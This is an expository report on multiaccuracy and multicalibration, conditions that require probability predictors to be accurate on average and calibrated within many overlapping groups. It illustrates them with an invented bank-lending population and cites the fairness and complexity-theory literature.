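# Multiaccuracy and multicalibration: accuracy and calibration of predicted probabilities on every group

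## Predictions, groups and the true label distribution

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are conditions on algorithms that predict probabilities. For example, a hospital's software puts a patient's risk of heart disease at 10 percent, or a bank's software puts a borrower's chance of repaying at 80 percent, and someone then uses that number to decide about the treatment or the loan. Both conditions compare predictions with how often the event happens within many groups of people, not just over the whole population. Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction in every group to match the true average there. Multicalibration is stricter and requires that, among the people in each group who receive a particular prediction, the true average matches that prediction. Both conditions grew out of research on algorithmic fairness. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and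 colleagues, 2026) describes them as extensions of two older ideas from forecasting, accuracy in expectation and calibration.

### Labels and the probabilities behind them

A predictor is a rule f that takes an individual's data x and returns a number f(x) between 0 and 1. This is the predicted probability that some yes/no event will happen, such as a borrower repaying a loan. The label y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

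The third quantity is p*(x), the true probability that y = 1 given x. The only other label, 0, has probability 1 − p*(x), so p*(x) determines the whole true label distribution. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduced multicalibration, treats each person's label as an independent draw that is 1 with probability p*(x).

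A label is easy to confuse with the probability it is drawn from. Suppose 200 borrowers each have p* = 0.8. The expected number who repay is 160, though 152 or 167 would not be surprising, and each borrower's label is either 0 or 1. A predictor that assigns 0.8 to all 200 matches p* exactly but differs from every label, by 0.2 for borrowers who repay and by 0.8 for those who don't. The target is p*, even though only the labels can be observed.

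The value of p* also depends on what x contains. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define p* as the probability given all the information available to the algorithm. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a more concrete definition. Each person has a feature vector, which lists the data held on them, and the true probability is the fraction of people with the same vector for whom the event happens. Those people may differ in other ways, but no rule that uses only the vector can tell them apart.

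The rest of this report uses a small invented population as an example. A bank has 800 borrowers. Each belongs to community A or community B and lives in a town or in the country, which gives four cells of 200 people. The average true probability of repaying in each cell is as follows.

| | Urban | Rural | Urban and rural together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
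| A and B together | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If the bank's data include only the community, a borrower from A has p* = 0.6. If the data also include place of residence, the same borrower has p* = 0.8 or p* = 0.4, although nothing about the borrower has changed. More columns might split the cells further, so the table gives averages.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that "an individual thing or event may be incorporated in many reference classes" (quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, 2026). Different classes yield different probabilities. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) illustrate the problem with life insurance in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. To estimate the chance that Alice dies within a year, an insurer might look at death rates among people of her age, sex and blood pressure. Adding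 her weight, job or marital status would generally change the estimate, and an insurer who conditions on everything has too few people to compute a rate from.

Modern data sets often include so much detail in x, such as a patient's genome or a borrower's browsing history, that no two people share the same x. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) observe in *Outcome Indistinguishability* that p* can then no longer be read as a fraction of similar people. One can instead suppose that nature assigns each individual a probability. Dwork and colleagues allow all of these probabilities to be 0 or 1, in which case the world is deterministic and only looks random to an observer with too little data or computing power.

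Labels alone cannot show which case holds. Roth and colleagues give a toy example in which x is just the date and y records whether it rained. The probability of rain may be 1/2 every day, or God may have picked the rainy days at random before the start of time, so that each day's probability is 0 or 1. The weather records would look the same either way.

The definitions in this report use only the average of p* over a set of people or days, never its value for one individual, and labels give a good estimate of that average when the set is large. In both rain worlds, the average of p* over a large set of dates is close to 1/2, provided that nobody looked at the rain record when choosing the dates. A predictor whose predictions average 0.7 over those dates is wrong in either world.

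### Calibration over a whole population

Calibration is the older of the two requirements that make up multicalibration, and the standard illustration is a weather forecast. In 1982 Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, called a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30 percent of the days for which the forecast was 30 percent. The same has to hold for every other value the forecaster uses. In symbols, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if

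E[y | f(x) = v] = v for every value v that f returns,

where E[y | f(x) = v] is the average label among the individuals whose prediction is v. Since labels average out to p*, the condition can equally be put in terms of true probabilities: among the individuals with f(x) = v, the average of p*(x) is v. No real predictor meets this exactly, so the working definitions will allow a tolerance.

In medicine, calibration means that of 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10 percent, about 10 have or develop the disease. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A study of two million patients found them almost equally good at ranking people by risk (0.771 and 0.776 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But NICE Framingham's risk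 estimates were consistently too high, so at the traditional cutoff for intervention, a risk of 20 percent, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

Calibration matters, but it is easy to achieve. Dawid noted that a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, the bank can give all 800 borrowers the prediction 0.5. This constant predictor is perfectly calibrated because 0.5 is the only value of v to check, and the average of p* over all borrowers is 0.5.

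Three other predictors are also perfectly calibrated. One gives 0.6 to everyone in A and 0.4 to everyone in B, another gives 0.7 to urban borrowers and 0.3 to rural ones, and the third gives each cell its own figure from the table. An urban borrower from A will therefore get 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, depending on which of the four predictors the bank uses. Gopalan and Hu (2025) make the same point about rain in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. One calibrated forecast can give a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and another can give 30 percent. The two don't contradict each other, because each is averaged over a different set of days.

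The constant predictor is inaccurate on average within groups. In A the true average is 0.6, so the prediction of 0.5 is 0.1 too low; in B it is 0.1 too high. The errors are twice as large when borrowers are grouped by place of residence. Urban borrowers repay at an average rate of 0.7 and rural borrowers at 0.3, so the prediction is 0.2 too low for urban borrowers and 0.2 too high for rural borrowers. It implies that 200 of the 400 urban borrowers will repay, but the expected number is 280. The predictor passes only because these errors cancel over all 800 people.

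In this example, each neglected group makes up half the population. Smaller groups are even easier to miss. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease-risk predictor that is calibrated over all patients but wrong for those with a certain medical history. If such patients are rare, the wrong predictions barely affect the overall calibration error, but they are still a good reason not to use the predictor on those patients.

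### Groups

A group S is a set of individuals on which the predictor has to be right, and C is the collection of all such groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues represent each group by a function c_S that returns 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. In the bank example, the function for the urban group returns 1 if the entry in the residence column is "urban".

Groups may overlap, and in the interesting cases they overlap heavily. An urban borrower from A belongs to A, to the urban group, to the A-urban cell and to the population as a whole. Even this tiny data set has nine groups: everyone, the two communities, the two places of residence and the four cells. Realistic data have far more. With 20 yes/no attributes, there are 77,520 ways to pick four and fix their values, and each defines a group, though some groups may be empty or very small. A group does not have to involve race, sex or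 any other sensitive attribute. Some later work, such as *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026), replaces the yes/no function with a weight.

Membership in a group can depend on x but not on y. This rules out the set of borrowers who repaid, on which even the true probabilities would be inaccurate. If p* is the same for everyone within a cell, its average among the roughly 400 borrowers who repay is about 0.6, while every label is 1. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude more generally that nobody can reasonably expect accuracy on a group that becomes identifiable only after the outcomes are known.

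### From a few large groups to very many

Calibration became a fairness condition through disputes over risk scores, above all in criminal justice. American courts use these scores to estimate the chance that a defendant will be arrested again. Critics charged that one widely used tool, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants because its errors fell unevenly. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues formalized the defenders' criterion as calibration within groups and proved that it generally conflicts with the critics' demand for balanced errors. They argue that if a score of 0.6 corresponds to different true rates in two groups, a judge or lender who knows this has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) reports that people who develop or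 audit risk tools typically check calibration, so that a score of 7, for example, means the same for white and Black defendants.

These checks covered a handful of large groups, which usually did not overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues thought that was far too coarse. In the bank example, the predictor that gives 0.6 to everyone in A and 0.4 to everyone in B is perfectly calibrated within each community. Yet urban borrowers from A, who repay at a rate of 0.8, get the same 0.6 as rural borrowers from A, who repay at a rate of 0.4. A lender could produce such a predictor out of malice. It could also do so to save effort, by carefully modeling only the customers who bring in the most money and assigning everyone else their group's average.

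Calibration on every subset of the population amounts to perfect prediction, which is impossible to achieve from a small sample of labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose an intermediate requirement. If an auditor later finds a set of people who did better than predicted, they may have been lucky, or the learning algorithm may have missed a pattern it could have found. The paper holds the algorithm responsible for every set it could have identified efficiently from the data. C is then the collection of all sufficiently large groups that a class of simple computations, such as combinations of four attributes or small decision trees, can pick out. A richer class gives a stronger guarantee. The paper appeared in 2017 and was formally published in 2018.

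Roth and colleagues cite a forerunner of this idea, a 1985 result by Dawid about forecasters who are calibrated on every subset of the data that a computer program could select. Any two such forecasters must eventually nearly agree, but only in the limit of infinite data, and Dawid noted that the criterion was of no practical use with finite data.

A closer relative came from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In 2009 Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved a theorem about imitating a complicated function with a simple one. In the notation used here, let p* be any function with values between 0 and 1, however complicated, and fix a family of test functions c and a small number ε. Then there is a predictor f, not much more complex than the tests themselves, such that for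 every test c in the family

|E[p*(x)·c(x)] − E[f(x)·c(x)]| ≤ ε.

If c is the yes/no function of a group, the inequality implies that the gap between the true and predicted averages on that group is at most ε divided by the group's share of the population, so the bound is looser for small groups. The predictor f may still be wrong about many individuals, but by the theorem, none of the tests can separate the people for whom f is too high from those for whom it is too low.

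Trevisan and colleagues wanted to derive several known theorems about graphs, numbers and computation from a common result, and had no interest in fairness. But their condition is the same as the weaker of the two conditions, as Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) later explained in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who credit them with the algorithm that achieves it, called the condition "multi-AE", for accuracy in expectation on many sets at once. Later papers call it multiaccuracy.

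## Multiaccuracy: correct on average in every group

The constant prediction of 0.5 passes a calibration check over all 800 borrowers, although it is 0.2 too low for the urban ones. Comparing the average prediction with the true average among urban borrowers alone reveals the error. Multiaccuracy extends this comparison to every group in a collection C.

### Accuracy in expectation on one group

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call a predictor accurate in expectation on a group S, up to a tolerance α, if

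|E_S[f(x) − p*(x)]| ≤ α,

where E_S is the average over the members of S. The quantity between the bars is the group's average error. It is positive when predictions run too high and negative when they run too low, and the condition is equally strict in both directions.

Multiplying α by the size of the group gives the allowed error as a number of people. For the 400 urban borrowers, of whom 280 should repay, α = 0.05 allows an error of 20 people, so the predictions can add up to anything from 260 to 300.

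If S is the whole population, the condition is accuracy in expectation over everyone, which Casacuberta and colleagues describe as "a very weak requirement". Calibration already implies it. If the true average is v among the people who receive each prediction v, then averaging over all values of v shows that the average prediction equals the true average for the whole population. The condition is hard to satisfy only when it has to hold on many groups at once.

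### The same condition on every group in C

A predictor is multiaccurate on C if it is accurate in expectation on every S in C, with the same α for every S. In the bank example, let C contain the whole population, the two communities and the two groups by place of residence. The table gives the average errors of the four predictors from the previous section, which are all perfectly calibrated over the whole population.

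| Prediction based on | A | B | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (0.5 for everyone) | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Community | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Residence | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 0.05, only the last predictor is multiaccurate. With α = 0.1, the predictor based on residence is too, and with α = 0.2, all of them are. Calibration over the population therefore doesn't imply multiaccuracy unless α is so large that multiaccuracy requires little.

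### Weights in place of groups

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, a paper that also corrects image, income and medical classifiers, state the condition in the more general form that Trevisan and colleagues had used for their test functions:

|E[c(x)(f(x) − y)]| ≤ α for every c in C.

C is now a class of functions that give each individual a number between −1 and 1, and the average is over the whole population. Kim and colleagues leave out the absolute value and instead include in C the negation, −c, of each group's function c. An upper limit on the average for −c limits how far the average for c can fall below zero, so the two versions are equivalent.

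This formula has the label y where the earlier one had p*(x). As with calibration, the two are interchangeable. Here, this is because c(x) and f(x) depend only on x. Kim and colleagues assume that x determines the label, so every true probability is 0 or 1, but the formula works without that assumption.

To recover the condition for a group, take c to be the group's yes/no function. Everyone outside S then contributes zero, and

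E[c_S(x)(f(x) − y)] = P(S) · E_S[f(x) − p*(x)],

where P(S) is the group's share of the population. The constant predictor has an average error of −0.1 on community A, which is half the population, so the weighted form gives −0.05.

A function c can also do things that a group cannot. Values between 0 and 1 act as partial membership, or what Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, call "fuzzy set membership". If a borrower spends three days a week in town, c(x) = 3/7 counts three sevenths of the error on that borrower toward the urban total. Negative values allow comparisons. Let c be +1 for urban borrowers and −1 for rural ones. The constant predictor's errors of −0.2 and +0.2, which cancel in the overall average, now add up:

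½ · (−0.2) − ½ · (+0.2) = −0.2.

The function c can also be income, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A predictor that is too pessimistic about rich borrowers and too optimistic about poor ones will fail this test, which doesn't require an income cutoff for "rich". *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) states the general condition that the errors y − f(x) should be nearly uncorrelated with every function in the class.

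Anyone who has fitted a regression has met this condition before. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, point out that it is what holds at the minimum of the squared error. Suppose the predictor is a weighted sum f(x) = Σ λ_c c(x) of the functions in C, and choose the weights λ_c to minimize E[(y − f(x))²]. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero:

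−2 E[c(x)(y − f(x))] = 0 for every c in C.

That is multiaccuracy with α = 0. For the bank, with functions for everyone, for community A and for urban residence, the minimum is at

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.2 · (1 if in A) + 0.4 · (1 if urban),

which gives 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, the true average of every cell. This perfect result owes something to luck. In the invented table, living in town raises the repayment rate by 0.4 in both communities, so a sum of two effects can reproduce all four cells. Real data are rarely so obliging.

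### How errors cancel

A correct average can hide wrong predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the starkest example. Every member of a group S has a true probability of 1/2, and the predictor assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the other half. The average prediction is

½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½,

so the predictor is accurate in expectation on S with α = 0. Yet each individual prediction is off by 1/2, which is as far from a true probability of 1/2 as a prediction can be. A bank that lends to anyone above 0.5 would accept half the group and reject the rest, although there is no difference between them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call this arguably discriminatory, since the predictor has created two categories where none existed.

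Gopalan and colleagues describe the broader problem as overconfidence within a group, meaning that the predictions spread further toward 0 and 1 than the true probabilities do. In this example, the average of f(x)² over S is 1/2, while the average of p*(x)² is 1/4. Multiaccuracy allows this because it constrains the average of f(x), not the average of f(x)².

In the second example, the errors lie in cells that anyone could name in advance. Suppose the bank's predictor, which we call the offsetting predictor, assigns 0.9 to urban and 0.3 to rural borrowers from A, and 0.5 to urban and 0.3 to rural borrowers from B. Each cell has 200 people.

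| Cell | True average | Prediction | Expected repayments | Predicted repayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, urban | 0.8 | 0.9 | 160 | 180 |
| A, rural | 0.4 | 0.3 | 80 | 60 |
| B, urban | 0.6 | 0.5 | 120 | 100 |
| B, rural | 0.2 | 0.3 | 40 | 60 |

Every cell is off by 0.1, or 20 people. On the four larger groups, the averages are nevertheless exactly right:

- A: (180 + 60) / 400 = 0.6
- B: (100 + 60) / 400 = 0.4
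- Urban: (180 + 100) / 400 = 0.7
- Rural: (60 + 60) / 400 = 0.3

These four groups correspond to the margins of the original table, the totals of its rows and columns. Predictions can be right on average in all four groups and still be wrong in every cell. Let e be the error in the A-urban cell. For the average over A to be right, the A-rural error must be −e. For the urban average to be right, the B-urban error must also be −e. The B-rural error must then be +e for the average over B to be right, and this makes the rural average right too. These constraints allow any e that keeps the predictions between 0 and 1, which here means any value from −0.2 to 0.2.

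The offsetting predictor, with e = 0.1, is far from the worst case. With e = −0.2, the predictions are 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0, and all four margins are still exactly right. But urban borrowers from B now rank above urban borrowers from A, even though those from A repay more often. The bank also expects no repayments from rural borrowers in B, although a fifth of them repay.

Casacuberta and colleagues explain the case of zero tolerance geometrically. If the error f − p* is orthogonal to every function in C, it is also orthogonal to every linear combination of them. Rural residence is one such combination, "everyone" minus "urban". Membership in the A-urban cell is the product of two functions, not a linear combination, so the constraints on the margins don't guarantee accuracy on average in that cell. Twenty yes/no attributes define 1,048,576 cells, but their margins give only 21 independent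 constraints, one for each attribute and one for the whole population.

The same cancellation affects other fairness criteria. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population split evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that gives positive decisions only to Black men and white women. Men, women, Black people and white people each receive positive decisions 50 percent of the time, but each combination of race and gender receives them always or never. The example concerns equal rates of decisions rather than accurate probabilities, but its positive and negative decisions follow the same pattern as the offsetting predictor's errors.

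They also report that standard learning methods produced similar violations on real data. The bank example shows how this can happen without malice. If we swap truth and prediction, the true averages are 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. When we fit the regression on community and residence again, it can only add one fixed amount for belonging to A and another for living in town, so the best fit is still 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. These predictions are off by 0.1 in every cell, although they are correct on average within each community and each place of residence.

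### What multiaccuracy guarantees

Multiaccuracy rules out systematic over- or underprediction for any group in C. If urban borrowers are in C, a lender's multiaccurate predictions for them can be too low by at most α on average. This may be enough for uses that depend on totals, such as deciding how much money to set aside for defaults in each region.

The guarantee depends on which groups are in C. Adding the A-urban cell to C reveals the offsetting predictor's error of 0.1 there. This one addition also limits the error in the other three cells. If the margins are exactly right and the A-urban error is at most α in size, then e is at most α in size, and so is the error in each of the other cells. In the weighted form, the A-urban error is 0.1 · ¼ = 0.025, so the tolerance must be below 0.025 to detect it.

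Kim and colleagues suggest taking C to be all combinations of four attributes, which covers the intersections of race, gender and any two other features. Covering every possible intersection soon becomes impractical. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) notes that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, which reduces statistical power. Even a large bank that divided its customers into a million subgroups would have too few people in most of them for a meaningful average.

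A rich enough C can also limit errors on individuals. Kim and colleagues prove this for their setting, in which x determines the label. Define a function s that is +1 for members of S with label 0, −1 for members with label 1, and 0 outside S. For a member with label 0, s(x)(f(x) − y) is f(x); for a member with label 1, it is 1 − f(x). Either way it is the size of the error, which is never negative, so nothing can cancel. Now suppose that C contains a function c whose average distance from s is at most τ. Multiaccuracy then keeps the average of s(x)(f(x) − y) at or below α + τ. Rounding f(x) to the nearer label can go wrong only where the error is at least 1/2. If S makes up at least a share γ of the population, rounding therefore misclassifies at most a fraction

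2(α + τ)/γ

of its members. With α = τ = 0.005 and a group that makes up a quarter of the population, the bound is 8 percent.

This theorem assumes that C already contains a function that nearly reproduces the labels in S. No function of x can do that when outcomes remain uncertain given x, as they do with loans.

Without such a function, a multiaccurate predictor can be useless. Suppose there are four equally large types of borrower, of which the first two always repay and the last two never do. Let C contain everyone, the first three types together, and the fourth type. If a predictor assigns 1, 0, 1 and 0 to the four types, its average prediction equals the repayment rate in each group in C, which is 1/2 for everyone, 2/3 for the first three types and 0 for the fourth. But half of the borrowers with prediction 1 repay, and so do half of those with prediction 0, so the predictions carry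 no information about repayment. Lending only to the first three types would be the right decision for three quarters of borrowers.

Casacuberta and colleagues prove that such failures are possible in general, but not when the predictor is perfectly multiaccurate and C contains a rule that is right about more than three quarters of people. Adding a requirement of calibration over the whole population would also exclude this predictor. Its errors are obvious when the people who received a 1 are examined separately from those who received a 0, a division that comes from the predictor and not from C.

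## Multicalibration: correct at every predicted value in every group

Multiaccuracy compares the average prediction with the average outcome over each whole group, so it can miss errors that show up only among people with the same prediction. Multicalibration requires a separate comparison for each predicted value within each group.

### Calibration on one group

Take a group S and a value v that the predictor returns for some of its members. The members who receive v form the set

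S_v = {x in S : f(x) = v}.

*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the 2017 paper, calls S_v, the members of S with predicted value v, a category. Since everyone in a category has the same prediction, only the true probabilities p*(x) need averaging. Calibration on S requires |v − E[p*(x)]|, with the average taken over S_v, to be at most α for every v.

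*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a classifier assigns a 63 percent chance of a malignant tumor to some of the Latine patients. Multicalibration with α = 0.05 requires that between 58 and 68 percent of those patients have one. The same requirement applies, with the range shifted to match, to every other prediction that Latine patients receive.

The published definition also has an exemption. A predictor is α-calibrated on S if S has a subset S′, containing at least a share 1 − α of its members, such that

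|v − E[p*(x) | x in S_v and S′]| ≤ α for every v that members of S′ receive.

The number α therefore limits both the size of a gap and the share of a group that the guarantee can leave out. With α = 0.05, the predictions for 20 of the 400 borrowers in A can be anything.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give two technical reasons for the exemption. The predictor has to learn from a small sample, and it has to round its predictions to a limited set of values. If only three members of S receive some value, their labels are very weak evidence about their average true probability. Casacuberta and colleagues add that the theorem guaranteeing a simple multicalibrated predictor needs a similar relaxation. Their version ignores values that very few people receive. If a predictor uses 20 values, and each ignored value goes to less than 0.1 percent of the population, the ignored people make up less than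 2 percent. If a predictor gives everyone a slightly different number, each category contains only one person, so working versions of multicalibration use intervals instead of exact values.

The exemption allows S′ to leave out only part of a category. Leaving out the members whose true probabilities are furthest from v shrinks the gap for the rest. Some later papers drop the exemption. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* requires S′ to be all of S, and *Scaffolding Sets* (2021) also imposes the condition at every value, noting that this is slightly stronger than the original definition.

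Other definitions average the gaps instead of limiting each one. Kanade's lecture notes, *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction* (2026), and *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) both weight each value's gap by how many people receive that value. A tiny category then has little effect on the average and needs no exemption, but the average can be small even when the gap at a rare value is large.

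### Why calibration limits the average error

A predictor that is α-calibrated on S is also accurate in expectation on S, with tolerance 2α. To see why, let t be the exempt share of S, which is at most α. The average error over S is

(1 − t) · (average error over S′) + t · (average error over the exempt members).

The average error over S′ is a weighted average of the errors at the separate values of v. Each of those is at most α in size, so their average is too. The definition says nothing about the exempt members, but a prediction and a probability both lie between 0 and 1, so their average error is at most 1. The total is therefore at most

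(1 − t)α + t ≤ 2α − α² ≤ 2α.

The middle bound is attainable. Let S have 100 members and let α = 0.1. Ninety members have a true probability of 0.4 and a prediction of 0.5. The other ten have a true probability of 0 and a prediction of 1. The predictor is 0.1-calibrated on S because those ten can be exempted. But the average prediction is 0.55 and the average true probability is 0.36, a difference of 0.19.

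Almost all of the doubling comes from the exemption. Without the exemption, t is 0 and the bound is α. Kanade's averaged version also implies multiaccuracy with the same tolerance, because the absolute value of an average of errors is at most the average of their absolute values.

### Calibration on every group in C

A predictor is α-multicalibrated on C if it is α-calibrated on every S in C. By the argument above, it is also multiaccurate on C with tolerance 2α. If the whole population is one of the sets in C, multicalibration implies ordinary calibration.

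Each group has its own S′, so a borrower who is exempt in one group may count in another. This limits the errors that the exemption allows. For example, if the 20 exempt borrowers in A also form a group in C, then with α = 0.05 at most one of them can be exempt in that smaller group.

The offsetting predictor is multiaccurate but far from multicalibrated. Its average error is exactly zero on A, B, urban and rural, but not among cases with the same prediction.

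| Group | Prediction | Who receives it | True average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Urban | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A | 0.3 | Rural | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | Urban | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | Rural | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Urban | 0.9 | A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Urban | 0.5 | B | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Rural | 0.3 | A and B | 0.3 | 0 |

With α = 0.1, the predictor is multicalibrated on the four groups without exempting anyone. With α = 0.05, it fails on A, B and urban.

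It fails on A even with exemptions. If everyone in a cell has the same true probability, leaving people out doesn't change the cell's average. If the probabilities vary within cells, leaving out the right people could help, but A would need at least 28 exemptions and has only 20. Raising the true average of A's urban borrowers from 0.8 to 0.85 means leaving out at least 12 people, even if all of them were certain to default. Lowering the average of A's rural borrowers from 0.4 to 0.35 means leaving out at least 16 more, even if all of them were certain to repay.

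The last row of the table shows that errors can still cancel under multicalibration. The predictor is wrong about both rural cells, but it assigns 0.3 to both, so they fall into one category and their errors cancel. Multicalibration allows this only between members of a group who have the same prediction, while multiaccuracy allows it between any members of the group.

The tolerance means something slightly different in papers that use the weighted form. Gopalan and colleagues and Casacuberta and colleagues average over everyone who receives v and count people outside S as zero:

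|E[c_S(x)(p*(x) − v) | f(x) = v]| ≤ α.

This multiplies the gap by the group's share of the people who receive v. Rural borrowers from A are half of the 400 people with prediction 0.3, so their gap of 0.1 counts as 0.05. A given α therefore allows a larger gap for a group that makes up a small part of a category.

### When the four groups determine the four cells

Multiaccuracy allowed errors as large as 0.2 in each cell even when the averages on A, B, urban and rural were exactly correct. Exact multicalibration (α = 0) on the same groups allows no error in any cell if the predictor gives everyone in a cell the same value.

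Within A, if the prediction for urban borrowers differs from the one for rural borrowers, the urban borrowers form their own category, and their prediction must be 0.8. If the two predictions are the same, the category is all of A, and the prediction must be 0.6. Within the urban group, the same reasoning gives 0.8 if A's urban borrowers are on their own and 0.7 if they share a prediction with B's urban borrowers. Only 0.8 is allowed in both groups. The other three cells work out in the same way.

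| Cell | Possible within its community | Possible within its place of residence | Possible in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, urban | 0.8 or 0.6 | 0.8 or 0.7 | 0.8 |
| A, rural | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.4 or 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B, urban | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.6 or 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B, rural | 0.2 or 0.4 | 0.2 or 0.3 | 0.2 |

This is true of the bank's numbers but not in general. Suppose instead that urban borrowers from A and rural borrowers from B repay at a rate of 0.7, and borrowers in the other two cells repay at 0.3. Then A, B, urban and rural all have a true average of 0.5. A constant prediction of 0.5 is exactly multicalibrated on all four groups, although it is off by 0.2 in every cell.

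In a table with two rows and two columns, this is the only way a multicalibrated predictor can be wrong. A cell with a wrong prediction can't be the only cell in its row or column with that prediction, so it must share the prediction with its neighbor in each. Those neighbors' predictions must also be wrong, or the errors would not cancel. The same argument applies to the neighbors, so all four cells must have a single prediction equal to the true average of every group. The bank's group averages are 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so no single prediction can match them all.

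### Differences that a category can hide

Getting every cell average right doesn't make the predictions right for individuals. Suppose that of the 200 urban borrowers from A, 100 are certain to repay and 100 have a true probability of 0.6. Their average is still 0.8. A predictor that assigns each borrower the average of their cell, so 0.8 for these 200, is exactly multicalibrated on all nine groups in the bank's data, including this cell. Yet it is off by 0.2 for every urban borrower from A. A bank that lends only above 0.85 would reject all 200, including the 100 who are certain to repay.

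This changes if a group in C separates the two halves. Suppose the bank's data also record whether someone has repaid an earlier loan, and only the certain repayers in this cell have done so. If those 100 people form a group in C, their prediction is 0.8 but their true average is 1.0. Exempting some of them doesn't help, since they all have the same true probability, so the predictor is not α-multicalibrated for any α below 0.2. Assigning 1.0 to this half and 0.6 to the other restores exact multicalibration.

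A broader group may also be enough. Suppose C contains the group of everyone who has repaid an earlier loan, and this group has 400 members, including the 100. The 100 are the only members with a prediction of 0.8, and they make up a quarter of the group, which is too many to exempt. At a much larger bank, the same kind of borrower might make up only 4 percent of the group, and with α = 0.05 they could all be exempt.

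Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a predictor assigns 1/2 to every member of a group although an identifiable half of the group has a true probability of 1. If the other half has a true probability of 0, the predictor is perfectly calibrated on the group as a whole, but it gives people who are certain to repay the same prediction as people who are certain to default.

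This is the reverse of the example in which everyone had a true probability of 1/2 and the predictor assigned 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. Calibration on the group is enough to rule out that predictor, because both of its predictions have a gap of 1/2. To rule out the predictor that assigns 1/2 to everyone even though their true probabilities differ, C must contain a group that picks out the half with probability 1. Gopalan and colleagues call giving similar predictions to all members of a varied group "algorithmic stereotyping."

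Calibration treats the two mistakes differently because an exactly calibrated prediction is the average of p* over its category. Averages can't be more spread out than the numbers that go into them. For a predictor that is exactly calibrated on S, this gives

E_S[f(x)²] ≤ E_S[p*(x)²].

The predictor that shows a nonexistent difference violates the inequality, because the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1/4. The one that misses a real difference satisfies it, with 1/4 on the left and 1/2 on the right. Multicalibration therefore rules out overconfidence in every group in C, but it rules out excessive caution only to the extent that the groups in C reveal the real differences.

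### From one group to every individual

The true probabilities p* satisfy multicalibration for every possible C. Among the members of any group with p*(x) = v, the average of p* is v, so every gap is zero. Adding groups to C can therefore make multicalibration harder to achieve, but never impossible in principle. Some combinations of fairness criteria, such as the one Kleinberg and colleagues studied, are different because generally no predictor can satisfy them.

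When C is small, many other predictors pass as well. If C contains only the whole population, predicting 0.5 for everyone passes. Even a large number of groups may not rule such predictors out. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* that a constant predictor is still approximately multicalibrated on a very large number of randomly chosen groups. A random half of the bank's 800 borrowers closely resembles the whole population, so its average true probability will rarely be more than 0.02 from 0.5.

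At the other extreme, C contains every individual as a group of one. Each category then has a single member, and with α below 1 that member can't be exempt. The condition becomes

|f(x) − p*(x)| ≤ α for every x,

and with α = 0 only p* itself passes. A small sample of labels can't ensure this, because most individuals have no label in it, and a single label would not reveal a probability anyway.

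Far fewer groups can be enough to force the predictions to equal p*. Suppose that for every number u, C contains the group of all individuals with p*(x) = u. Any category within that group has a true average of u, so predicting anything other than u for it produces a gap. If everyone in each of the bank's other three cells has the same true probability, only four such groups exist even after the split: 100 borrowers at 1.0, 300 at 0.6, 200 at 0.4 and 200 at 0.2.

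Globus-Harris and colleagues credit this sufficient condition to Burhanpurkar and colleagues (2021), who also proposed ways to search for such groups. A search is needed because listing the groups requires knowing p*.

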